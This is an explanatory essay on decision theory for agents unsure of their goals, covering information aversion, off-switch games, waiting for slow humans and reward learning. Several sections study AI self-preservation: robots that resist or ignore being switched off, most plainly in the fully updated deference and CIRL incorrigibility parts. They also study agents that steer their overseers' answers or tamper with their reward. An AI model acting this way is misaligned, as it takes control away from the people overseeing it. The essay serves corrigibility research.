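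The logarithmic agent is the same kind that would give something up for early news about finished work. In that case it wanted to hear the result of a gamble it already faced, whereas here it faces no gamble until it settles its value uncertainty.

The reversal also depends on how the designer scores work the robot does while its goal is open. If the owner will name the goal before anyone scores the work, the compromise is a gamble between 13 and 1, which the logarithmic robot values at about 3.6, so it would rather settle for 4. Scoring by the average makes leaving the goal open look safe because it ignores that only one of the two goals is right.

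Under average scoring, the robot has a reason to stop the owner from answering, and the owner would lose 1.5 on average if it did. Risk aversion doesn't protect the owner against steering either. A coin with "cook" on both sides guarantees a score of 16 to any robot whose learning process counts it. That is 7.5 better than the best alternative for the robot that maximises its expected score, and 9 better for the risk-averse robot, which uses logarithmic scoring. The risk-averse robot therefore gains more from the loaded coin than the other robot does, even though it turns down a fair coin.

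### Free information that a cautious agent declines

So far, the agent has avoided an answer because the answer would change its goal. Under some decision rules, an agent will also refuse free information about a goal it can't change. Good's theorem rules this out for agents that maximise expected utility, but many proposed alternatives drop independence, one of the assumptions behind expected utility. Independence requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it when you have only, say, a one-in-four chance of getting to play whichever you choose.

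People often violate independence. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky with 95 subjects, in which 80% preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. But 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both odds divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in each.

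Wakker (1988) showed in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates independence will turn down free information in some situation. Suppose someone with both of these majority preferences must choose between the two smaller chances, and we offer to tell them first whether the one-in-four event has happened. If it has, they will take the sure 3,000, so accepting our offer amounts to choosing the 25% chance of 3,000. They prefer the 20% chance of 4,000, so they would rather not be told.

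Wakker considers this a reason to accept independence. His argument shows that such a situation exists, but not that it is common. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, points out that the argument works only if both gambles depend on the same event. If each depends on a different event, the same person may welcome the information.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this kind, called risk-weighted expected utility. List an option's possible payoffs from worst to best as u₁ to uₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its value is

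u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The agent starts from the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less and the agent is more cautious. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that John Quiggin proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people choose. Easwaran extends it to agents that put avoiding the worst outcome ahead of everything else.

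Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives a small example with r(p) = p² that we can apply to the robot. The owner wants cooking with probability 1/6, washing with probability 1/3, and nothing done with probability 1/2. The robot can do some of each job, which scores 2 if the owner wants cooking and 1 if they want washing. Or it can wash everything, which scores −1 if the owner wants cooking and 4 if they want washing. Both options score 0 if the owner wants nothing done.

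| What the robot hears first | What it then does | Risk-weighted value | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Some of each | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Whether the owner wants anything done | Washes everything, if so | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| Exactly what the owner wants | The better option for that goal | 0.72 | 1.67 |

If the robot learns that the owner wants something done, the chance that the owner wants washing rises to 2/3. The robot then values washing everything at 1.22 and doing some of each at 1.11, so it will wash everything. It can foresee this choice before it hears anything, when it values a plan to wash everything at only 0.14. It would therefore give up as much as 0.14 of value to avoid being told. An owner who cared about the average payoff would want it to listen.

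In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) traces such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. If the owner wants cooking, the partial answer leads the robot to wash everything and score −1 instead of 2. An agent that maximises expected utility always finds this risk worth taking under Good's premises, but a more cautious agent may not.

The robot still wants the complete answer. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) shows that perfect information is never unwelcome to any agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition, even if the agent violates independence. Wakker's problem therefore concerns partial answers, which are the kind people usually give.

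Rewarding the agent for having accurate beliefs may not fix this. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) show in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that an agent which applies Buchak's rule to the accuracy of its beliefs may also do better by its own standard if it avoids evidence.

### When information makes the agent less certain

An agent that can't put an exact probability on something may use a range instead. If it judges each action by the worst case in that range, information can hurt it in another way.

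Suppose the robot knows that its owner is equally likely to want cooking or washing, and that the compromise earns 4 instead of the usual 6. It does best to pick a job, which is worth 5 per period. A stranger then offers to say what the owner wants. The robot has no idea how reliable the stranger is, so the stranger's chance of being right could be anything from 0 to 1. Whether the stranger says "cook" or "wash", the probability that the owner wants cooking could then also be anything from 0 to 1. The robot started with a probability of exactly one half, and either answer leaves it with no idea, an effect statisticians call dilation.

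After the tip, both jobs have a worst case of 0, so the robot chooses the compromise and earns 4. It would have given up as much as 1 per period not to hear from the stranger. If the compromise still earned the original 6, the tip would make no difference, because the robot would compromise either way.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, found that Good's theorem does not carry over to the usual decision rules for agents with imprecise probabilities. They prefer rules that allow an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to. They describe the problem as one for agents with imprecise "beliefs and/or desires", so it may also arise for an agent that can't assign exact probabilities to its candidate goals.

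An agent that has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility can still be harmed by looking if it can't tell exactly what it has seen. Ye describes a clock with four unmarked positions and a hand that you can see only from a distance, so a look rules out only the position opposite the hand. You can bet on whether the hand's position is odd or even, winning $0.40 if right and losing $0.60 if wrong. Without looking, you would refuse both bets. If the hand is at an even position, a look leaves two odd possibilities and one even one, so you bet on odd and lose. If it is at an odd position, you bet on even and lose.

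The clock example depends on the disputed assumption that you can't tell which three positions your look has left open. If you could, you would know that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow take such cases seriously and replace the advice to look first with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is useful only when it lets you do that.

### Should the agent commit in advance?

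These agents disagree with their own later selves. The robot with the squared weights wants to do some of each job, but knows that it will change its mind if it hears that the owner wants something done. Critics call this inconsistency a fault in the decision rule, though defenders can reply that the agent should make a plan and stick to it.

Ye develops this second reply. Free information often adds plans and never removes any, because the agent can always ignore what it hears. So an agent that is certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand can't be worse off for listening. Philosophers call such an agent resolute, and call an agent sophisticated if it expects to choose afresh later and takes this into account now. A resolute robot could plan to do some of each job whatever it hears, or to pick a job whatever the stranger says. In the clock example, it could look and still refuse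 both bets.

Some philosophers think every rational agent should be resolute, while others think an earlier plan has no authority once the agent's preferences have changed. Wakker's argument assumes that the person can't bind herself, which is usually true of people. The designer of an artificial agent can fix its whole policy before it starts, so commitment is more practical there. But an agent that recalculates its best action at every step is in the same position as a person who can't commit.

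Commitment may not help the owner, however. Campbell-Moore and Salow say that it rescues the value of evidence "somewhat trivially". For example, the resolute robot no longer has a reason to avoid the owner, so it lets the owner say that something needs doing, but it then does some of each job as it had already planned. Its average payoff is still 0.67, when acting on the answer would have brought 1.17.

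### One full answer or several partial ones

An anxious student might want an exam grade as soon as possible but still prefer waiting for the final mark to hearing the result of each question separately. Dillenberger uses this example to distinguish a preference about when news arrives from a preference about whether it arrives in pieces.

Dillenberger's theory covers people who value a gamble in stages, replacing each later gamble with its certainty equivalent and then applying the same rule to what remains. They don't care when the news comes, as long as it all comes at once. Dillenberger proves that such a person always likes one complete announcement at least as much as gradual news exactly when their choices satisfy a condition called negative certainty independence. Under this condition, if you prefer a gamble to a sure amount, mixing both with the same third gamble doesn't change your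 preference. The usual answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions satisfy it, because people choose the sure amount at first but find it less appealing once it is no longer certain. The condition is also equivalent to valuing perfect information at least as highly as any other source of information.

For example, suppose the robot has finished a piece of work that scores 10 under one of four equally likely goals and 0 under the others. The owner can either name the goal or answer two yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. The robot can't act on the answers. It is averse to disappointment, in a way that the economist Faruk Gul modelled in 1991, and counts any shortfall below a gamble's certainty equivalent twice. The certainty equivalent v of a chance p of 10 then satisfies

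p(10 − v) = 2(1 − p)v.

If the owner names the goal, the robot has a one-in-four chance of 10, which it values at 1.43. If the owner answers the questions one at a time, the first answer leaves the robot with either no chance of 10 or an even chance, and it values the even chance at 3.33. Before the first answer, the robot has an even chance of reaching that position, and it values this prospect at only 1.11. The overall chance of 10 is the same in both cases, but separate answers expose the robot to possible disappointment twice.

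Dillenberger shows that for a broad class of these preferences, splitting the news about any gamble into enough stages brings the gamble's value as close as we like to that of its worst prize.

People usually give feedback in pieces, such as a correction one day and a comparison between two options the next. Under Good's premises, each piece either helps an agent that maximises expected utility or makes no difference to it. An agent like Dillenberger's must weigh each piece's help against its dislike of partial news, so it may put off reading corrections until they have all arrived. It may also have another reason to settle its goal arbitrarily. If its learning process accepts a random draw between the four goals, the draw settles the goal in one step and is worth 1.43, compared with 1.11 for the owner's two answers. The robot would prefer the draw even if it came no sooner than the owner's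 second answer. Like the application to finished work, this is derived from Dillenberger's theory, which doesn't discuss agents that are unsure of their goals.

The evidence on whether people have this preference is mixed. In an experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues that Dillenberger cites, subjects had to commit to the same investment for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result of each draw invested less than those who would hear only the final result, although neither group could change its investment in between. But in Gul and colleagues' three-box experiment, most students chose gradual news when only one box held a prize.

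A designer can't tell from an agent's caution whether it will want feedback all at once or in stages. Dillenberger proves that, among agents whose decision rules have the same form as Buchak's, only expected-utility maximisers always weakly prefer a single announcement. For example, an agent with r(p) = p², as before, might have an even chance of getting either a sure 1 or a gamble with about a 71% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing. It values this at 1 if it first learns which of the two it has, and at 0.85 if it learns everything at once. So the robot that would give up some value to avoid hearing whether its owner wanted anything done would also give up some here to learn first which of the two it has.

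A designer might instead look for an agent that never objects to hearing news sooner. Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models*, show that if an agent always weakly prefers early news, the recursive versions of the most common alternatives to expected utility, including rules like Buchak's and Gul's, almost reduce to the form Kreps and Porteus proposed in 1978.

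## How long will an agent wait for a slow human?

An agent that can change its own goal may hurry for reasons that have little to do with its human. Suppose instead that the goal is a fact the agent can't change, and that the agent maximises an expected sum of discounted rewards. A coin toss then gives it no information about the goal, so it needs an answer from the human or other evidence about what the human wants. If the human is slow, the agent has to decide how long to wait and what to do in the meantime.

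The standard model for this is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward function R_θ depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The assistant's actions cannot change θ, so its learning process is uninfluenceable.

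How much a human's action reveals about θ depends on what the human would have done with a different goal. If the owner walks past the kitchen in silence, the robot learns little, unless an owner who wanted dinner would have stopped to ask for it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the human's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) tested the model in Minecraft, with an assistant that helps a person build a structure without knowing in advance what it is. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and its helpfulness ratings came close to those of an expert human assistant. But the participants were building the whole time, so the assistant kept getting evidence about the goal. The cook-or-wash robot's owner is away, so the robot gets no evidence until the owner answers.

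### Why uncertainty makes an agent defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small assistance game. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human, but the robot doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, and the better of its other two options is worth max{E[U], 0}. The incentive to defer is the difference,

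Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max{E[U], 0}.

This is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts in Good's theorem. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Say the robot plans to use up the last of the flour, and this plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Going ahead has an expected value of 4. If the owner vetoes the plan whenever it is bad, asking first has an expected value of 7, so Δ is 3. A robot already certain about U would gain nothing by asking.

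This result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking is worth 6.0, and at 30% it is worth 4.0, the same as going ahead. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure the plan is good, it expects 9 from going ahead and only 8.5 from asking an owner who is wrong 10% of the time, so it doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

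They also give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the human allows a plan of value U with probability π(U), then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow a plan as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term can only reduce the gain from deferring. So the robot defers only if it is uncertain enough and the human is, on average, more likely to allow better plans. If the switch went off at random, π′ would be zero and the robot would never gain by deferring to it.

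Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar result for a robot that learns from a human's stated preferences. If the human has limited judgement, the robot stays under supervision only if it tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of the human's utility, rather than relying on a single best prediction. They add that people may look less rational than they are, because someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently next time. The robot will treat this as error and defer less.

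A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The human in the off-switch game also replies at once. Suppose instead that the owner never errs but takes n periods to reply, and the robot does nothing else while it waits. Asking about the flour is then worth 7 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.1 after five periods and 3.7 after six. The robot will wait up to five periods for permission to do something it expects to be worth 4. The robot that is 95% sure won't wait even one period. But if the plan looks bad on average, the robot will wait as long as it takes, because its only alternative is to drop the plan.

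### An answer that may come at any time

The cook-or-wash robot can do useful work while it waits. So far its owner has always answered after five periods. Now let the owner answer with probability p before each new period, starting with period 1. The value W of waiting satisfies

W = 6 + 0.9[100p + (1 − p)W],

because the robot earns 6 now and then either has the answer, which is worth 100, or is back where it started.

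| Chance of an answer each period | Average wait | Value of waiting | Loss compared with knowing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 periods | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.02 | 50 periods | 66.1 | 33.9 |
| 0 | No answer | 60 | 40 |

An owner who always takes exactly five periods was worth 83.6 to the robot. One who takes five periods on average is slightly better, because discounting makes an early answer gain more than a late one loses.

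This robot never has a reason to stop waiting, since it can compromise in the meantime, which is the best it can do without an answer. If it has to stay idle while it waits, it will wait only if p is above one sixth. At p = 0.2, idle waiting is worth 64.3, compared with 60 for giving up and compromising forever. Since the chance of an answer is the same in every period, a robot willing to wait one period is willing to wait indefinitely.

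In practice, silence is often a sign that nobody is going to answer. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that its owner is reachable and a 5% chance that the owner has lost the phone. A reachable owner answers with probability 0.2 each period, so each silent period makes the lost phone more likely. An idle robot should keep waiting only while it is more than five-sixths sure that the owner is reachable, so it gives up after six silent periods.

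Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied the more general case, in which what the agent does before the answer affects what it can do afterwards. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who may drive to a place near many likely customers. In their delayed specification assistance game, the human reveals the whole reward function at a random time. The agent can't learn anything about the function before then or influence when the human reveals it.

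They prove that the best policy before the answer balances two things: the reward the agent expects on average over its possible goals, and its ability to pursue whichever goal the human names. Their Theorem 2.9 covers a human who answers with the same probability p at every step. The agent should then behave as if it had the known reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*_R(s, γ)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. The expectations run over the possible reward functions, and V*_R(s, γ) is the most the agent could earn from state s onwards if R were the right one. In each state, then, the agent counts the average reward there in case the human stays silent, and its average prospects from there in case the human answers.

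The theorem turns a problem with hidden information, which is generally very hard to solve, into an ordinary one that standard methods solve efficiently. It also shows that as the human gets slower (p approaches zero), the ability to serve other goals drops out of the agent's objective, and the agent maximises average reward.

Turner and colleagues point out that keeping options open can be risky, because an agent that wants to stay able to pursue many goals may stop people from correcting it or move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

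### Acts that the agent can't undo

The robot's compromise leaves it free to do either job later. Suppose it could also remove the wall between the laundry room and the kitchen. It would then earn 7 per period from the compromise instead of 6, whichever goal is right, but it could never rebuild the wall. If the goal turned out to be washing, it would earn 7 per period from then on instead of 10.

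| Chance of an answer each period | Leave the wall | Knock it down now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| 0.02 | 66.1 | 72.3 |

The robot knocks down the wall if the owner is slow to answer and otherwise leaves it alone. The two plans are equally good when the owner has about a 7.4% chance of answering in each period, which is an average wait of 13.5 periods. So a slow human can lead an agent to make a permanent choice even when the agent can't influence its goal and knows it may be wrong.

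Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and separate work by Claude Henry considered choices such as whether to build on a wilderness. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) summarise the result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. There is a reason to delay an irreversible investment, even though waiting has a cost, if future benefits are uncertain and the decision maker may learn more. Under their formal definition, the irreversibility effect holds if someone who expects better information makes a first choice at least as close to full flexibility as the one they would make if they expected worse information.

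A robot that ignored the chance of an answer would value knocking down the wall at 70 and leaving it at 60. With p = 0.2, leaving the wall is better by 6.1, so the robot should add about 16.1 to the value of leaving it. Economists call this correction the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the matching rule that firms should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

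Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices, like the one about the wall, and for benefits that are proportional to the investment. Later economists found exceptions when the decision maker can choose how much to invest and benefits are not proportional. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect still holds widely and that the real exceptions are rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one, an agent with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Because better information improves the future on average, such an agent may use up more today to even out its consumption over time.

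Waiting can also be irreversible. If the flour will spoil before the owner answers, waiting rules out baking, just as throwing the flour away would. An agent that treats doing nothing as the safe option will overlook this loss.

Methods that penalise an agent's impact usually penalise any plan that leads to a large change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an agent that can start such a plan, but pauses to ask for more information when its next action would destroy its ability to pursue another goal that may be right. The robot could clear the laundry room and draw up the plans while it waits, but it would stop before using the hammer.

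An agent may not need to ask first when the human can easily correct its mistakes. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. When users in one question-answering test could correct wrong answers, the assistant asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods tested. A language model simulated the users in this test, and the assistant looks only one step ahead, so it could miss harm that takes several steps to appear.

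### Quicker evidence than the human's answer

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can't learn its goal before the human speaks. A household robot, however, could look at old shopping lists or at how full the laundry basket is. Suppose it can get such evidence immediately, and the evidence points to the right job 90% of the time. By acting on it, the robot earns 9 per period on average, so the owner's answer adds only 1 per period instead of 4.

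| Chance of an answer each period | Without the reading | With the reading | What the reading is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.7 | 96.4 | 10.7 |
| 0.02 | 66.1 | 91.5 | 25.4 |
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

The robot would give up more for the reading if its owner were slower to answer. Once it has the reading, the owner's answer matters less to it. With p = 0.02, the robot would sacrifice up to 0.72 per period to keep the telephone connected if it had no reading, but no more than 0.18 if it had one. If keeping the telephone connected requires no sacrifice, the robot has no reason to disconnect it, because the answer can still improve its choice.

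If the reading is as accurate as the robot believes, the owner is better off too, but if it is less accurate, the owner can be worse off. Suppose the robot believes the reading is 90% accurate when it is no better than chance. At p = 0.2, following it leaves the owner 3.6 worse off than compromising would. At p = 0.02, the difference is 8.5, because the mistake goes uncorrected for longer.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, worked out when an agent should search for missing information and when it should ask a human who is only sometimes available. A purchasing agent, for instance, may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can look through old orders, ask the manager, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records at all. If the agent has finished its other work and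 has already asked, it should keep searching while the human is away as long as

q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

Here q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, and a is the chance that the human is available in a given period. The costs are η to the human for answering, w for each period of delay, and c for each search. The average wait for the human is 1/a periods, so a slower human makes more searching worthwhile. In the paper's numerical example, the human is available half the time and the agent stops after five failed searches. If we lower the human's availability to one period in ten, the agent stops after seven.

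A slow human doesn't always get fewer questions, because an agent with other work can do it while it waits. Wang and colleagues show that such an agent may ask sooner than one with no other work. In one example, adding one unit of other work changes the agent's best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the human has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When several agents share one human, each question also delays the others, and an agent that ignores this tends to ask too much and search too little. These results assume that a successful search always finds the right answer, so they don't cover the case of the misleading reading.

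In other recent models, the human doesn't have to state the goal in full. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), the assistant makes proposals and learns from the user's responses, allowing for the user's limited ability to judge them. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the human's action and the shared reward in each round but never the human's preferences, so it can't work out what reward a different response would have brought. An agent with this kind of feedback doesn't have to wait for one decisive answer, but it may stay partly uncertain for a long time.

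### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. They note that with another source, the robot may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards this as a basic obstacle and calls it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out the argument. An AI that is unsure of its goal may let people switch it off, because they know more about the goal and will pursue it reasonably well themselves. But the AI may do better by refusing, continuing to learn from the people around it, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this,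 it has a reason to resist now.

Suppose the robot's owner comes home, reaches for the off switch and intends to do the right job by hand from then on, which earns 7 per period or 70 in total. A robot that expects to learn nothing more can earn only 60 by compromising, so it lets the owner switch it off. If watching the owner for one period would reveal the goal, refusing is worth 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, so the robot resists. If learning takes n periods, refusing is worth 60 + 40 × 0.9ⁿ, which stays above 70 up to n = 13, so the robot accepts the off switch only if it expects to need at least fourteen periods to learn what the owner wants. Slow learning makes an agent wait longer for its human, and in this example it also makes the agent easier to switch off.

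By the robot's estimate, resisting is also better for the owner, who would get 96 instead of 70. That is true if the owner wants either cooking or washing. But the owner may want something the robot has given zero probability, such as an empty kitchen for the builders. The robot will then work out which of its two goals better fits the owner's behaviour and pursue that one, and the owner will get nothing.

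Michael Cohen, who works on the safety of advanced agents, points out that an agent that expects no future observation to change its probabilities acts exactly as if it had one known reward function, the average of the possible ones. The cook-or-wash robot would then compromise forever and have no reason to consult anybody. Cohen suggests that safety proposals based on uncertainty should focus instead on how much the agent still expects to learn, and warns that this can fall towards zero quite quickly as the agent follows its own policy.

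Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, replied to Yudkowsky's argument in the Astral Codex Ten post. Russell's main objection is that an agent becomes certain of a very bad goal only if its designers gave the right goal a probability of zero, which they should never do. If the agent's goal is only slightly wrong and people get 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the agent. Russell also argues that the off-switch analysis applies to "refuse and keep observing" because that is itself a plan. Unless the plan is certain to be harmless, he says, the agent should announce it and let the human decide.

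Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The worry is that, under any rule people now know how to write for inferring human goals, the agent's average goal would by then be far from what they value. A perfect rule would produce an agent that does what people want, but even that agent wouldn't let them edit the rule. Some researchers accept this reasoning but see no harm in it, since people would have no reason to switch off an agent that was maximising the right thing. A reply to *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes the problem as one of corrigibility, meaning whether an AI shuts down when people ask it to, rather than whether its goals are good.

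Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it fits the robot's numbers. Resisting the owner is worth 26 more than giving in if the goal is on the robot's list, but loses everything if it isn't.

### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a single programming error can do. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for this kind of model. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe act, worth 1, and a risky act, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows the risky act's value and advises the robot. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so the risky act appears to be worth either 2 or 54.

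The faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the human advises, since both of its possible values look better than 1. This leads to −50 in 5% of all cases. Even if the human always gives the best advice and every correct robot follows it, the average result is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the human can press before the damage occurs. The switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on and ignores the order to shut down. The robot is still uncertain about its goal and learns from the human's behaviour, but the true goal isn't among those it considers possible.

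If the designers instead hard-wire the robot to stop when the human presses the switch, the human can advise the safe act and press the switch whenever the robot heads for the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. But this gain disappears if the faulty robot can find another way, unaffected by the switch, to reach the same outcome. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a correct model of everything people might want.

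Carey chose the payoffs to make the failure clear, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are. Carey also recounts an opposing result, proved by Smitha Milli and colleagues in 2017, that a robot with correct probabilities does no harm on average when it departs from a human's orders. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records the resulting disagreement over whether such disobedience is desirable. Milli's theorem assumes that the robot's model is right, but people usually want to switch a robot off because they suspect its model is wrong.

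## Which reward-learning methods create the pressure?

Designers build agents that learn their goals in several ways, and not all of them would behave like the cook-or-wash robot. Four questions predict what an agent will do about an unsettled goal:

- Can its own acts change which reward function it ends up with? If they can't, only real evidence about the goal is of any use to it.
- Does it lose reward while the question is open? The cook-or-wash robot loses 4 per period by compromising, but some agents lose nothing.
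- Does its planning horizon reach past the moment of learning? An answer that comes after the last reward an agent plans for is worth nothing to it.
- Does its objective value early answers in themselves, as recursive utility can?

An agent that loses reward by waiting, plans far enough ahead and can't change its goal will hurry to get real evidence about what that goal is. If it can change its goal, it picks one arbitrarily when the possible goals are equally rewarding, and otherwise steers toward the more rewarding one. It avoids learning about its goal when the likely answer would earn it less reward than staying uncertain.

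### How each method learns a goal

Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to score highly on the reward model. In the simplest version, the reward model stays frozen during training. This fixes the estimate of what people like in general, but what a particular user wants is still uncertain in every conversation. *AssistanceZero* argues that RLHF discourages an assistant from hedging or asking clarifying questions, because it trains the assistant to produce highly rated single replies.

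Suppose a clarifying question scores 3, a compromise answer scores 6 and the right answer, which the model can identify only by asking, scores 10. A model that maximises the score of one reply gives the compromise. Over two replies, with a discount factor of 0.9, asking first is worth 3 + 9 = 12 and compromising twice is worth 6 + 5.4 = 11.4, so the model asks. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lengthens the horizon in roughly this way. It uses logged conversations to estimate how well a conversation will go after each reply, and rewards the reply by that estimate.

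Many developers also retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the cycle: train the reward model on human comparisons, train the policy to score highly on it, and sample new pairs of answers from the updated policy for people to compare. It lists Claude and the LLaMA models among the systems in which this has worked.

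In active reward learning, the agent chooses what to ask and gives up some reward for each question. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that earns reward all the time but sees how much only when it gives up some reward to look. When the agent chooses repeatedly between the same few options, its best plan is to look for a while and then never again, because a look is worth less as the remaining time shrinks. They assume that the answer comes immediately. If the cook-or-wash robot could give up reward for an immediate answer, it would do so in period 0 or never, and it would give up at most 40.

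In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) instead let the agent ask all its questions before the real work starts. In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Both of its promising routes pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so it asks only about the apple and the corn. The method tries to ask few questions, but a slow answer doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

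Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. Usually the agent finishes learning before it acts, but an agent with a single continuous life does both at once. In an assistance game, the human may also act to teach the agent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) mentions earlier work in which neural networks playing such a game developed ways to seek information and answer questions.

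*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a comparison similar to Armstrong's kitchen-lever example, using agents that move rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function initially favours rocks, but the user wants diamonds and will correct the function if the agent visits. A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so it changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that treats the user's wish as a hidden fact visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the correction is trustworthy.

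The standard agent is in the same position as an agent whose goal is whatever a human later says it is. Armstrong and colleagues describe an algorithm that prompts a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded if the user enters it correctly. The algorithm then has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### Cautious versions

A designer can make any of these agents more cautious. One way is to value the future with a recursive risk measure, which can make early answers valuable in themselves. Another is to plan for the worst cases, as in *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), which draws N reward functions from the agent's beliefs and trains the policy against the k that are worst for it. One of its experiments tests whether an agent that classifies handwritten digits learns to ask for help.

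A worst-case planner may toss a coin without settling which goal is right. Suppose the robot's compromise earns only 4. Each job earns 0 in its worst case, but choosing between them at random earns 5 on average under either goal. If the designer allows random policies, the robot therefore tosses a coin every period. From outside, its first toss looks exactly like arbitrary settling, but the robot still regards the goal as open and will do what the owner says when the answer comes.

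*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when the agent's value estimates disagree with each other or when human annotators disagree. In Singha's tests, the method cut reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward function) by up to 93.6%.

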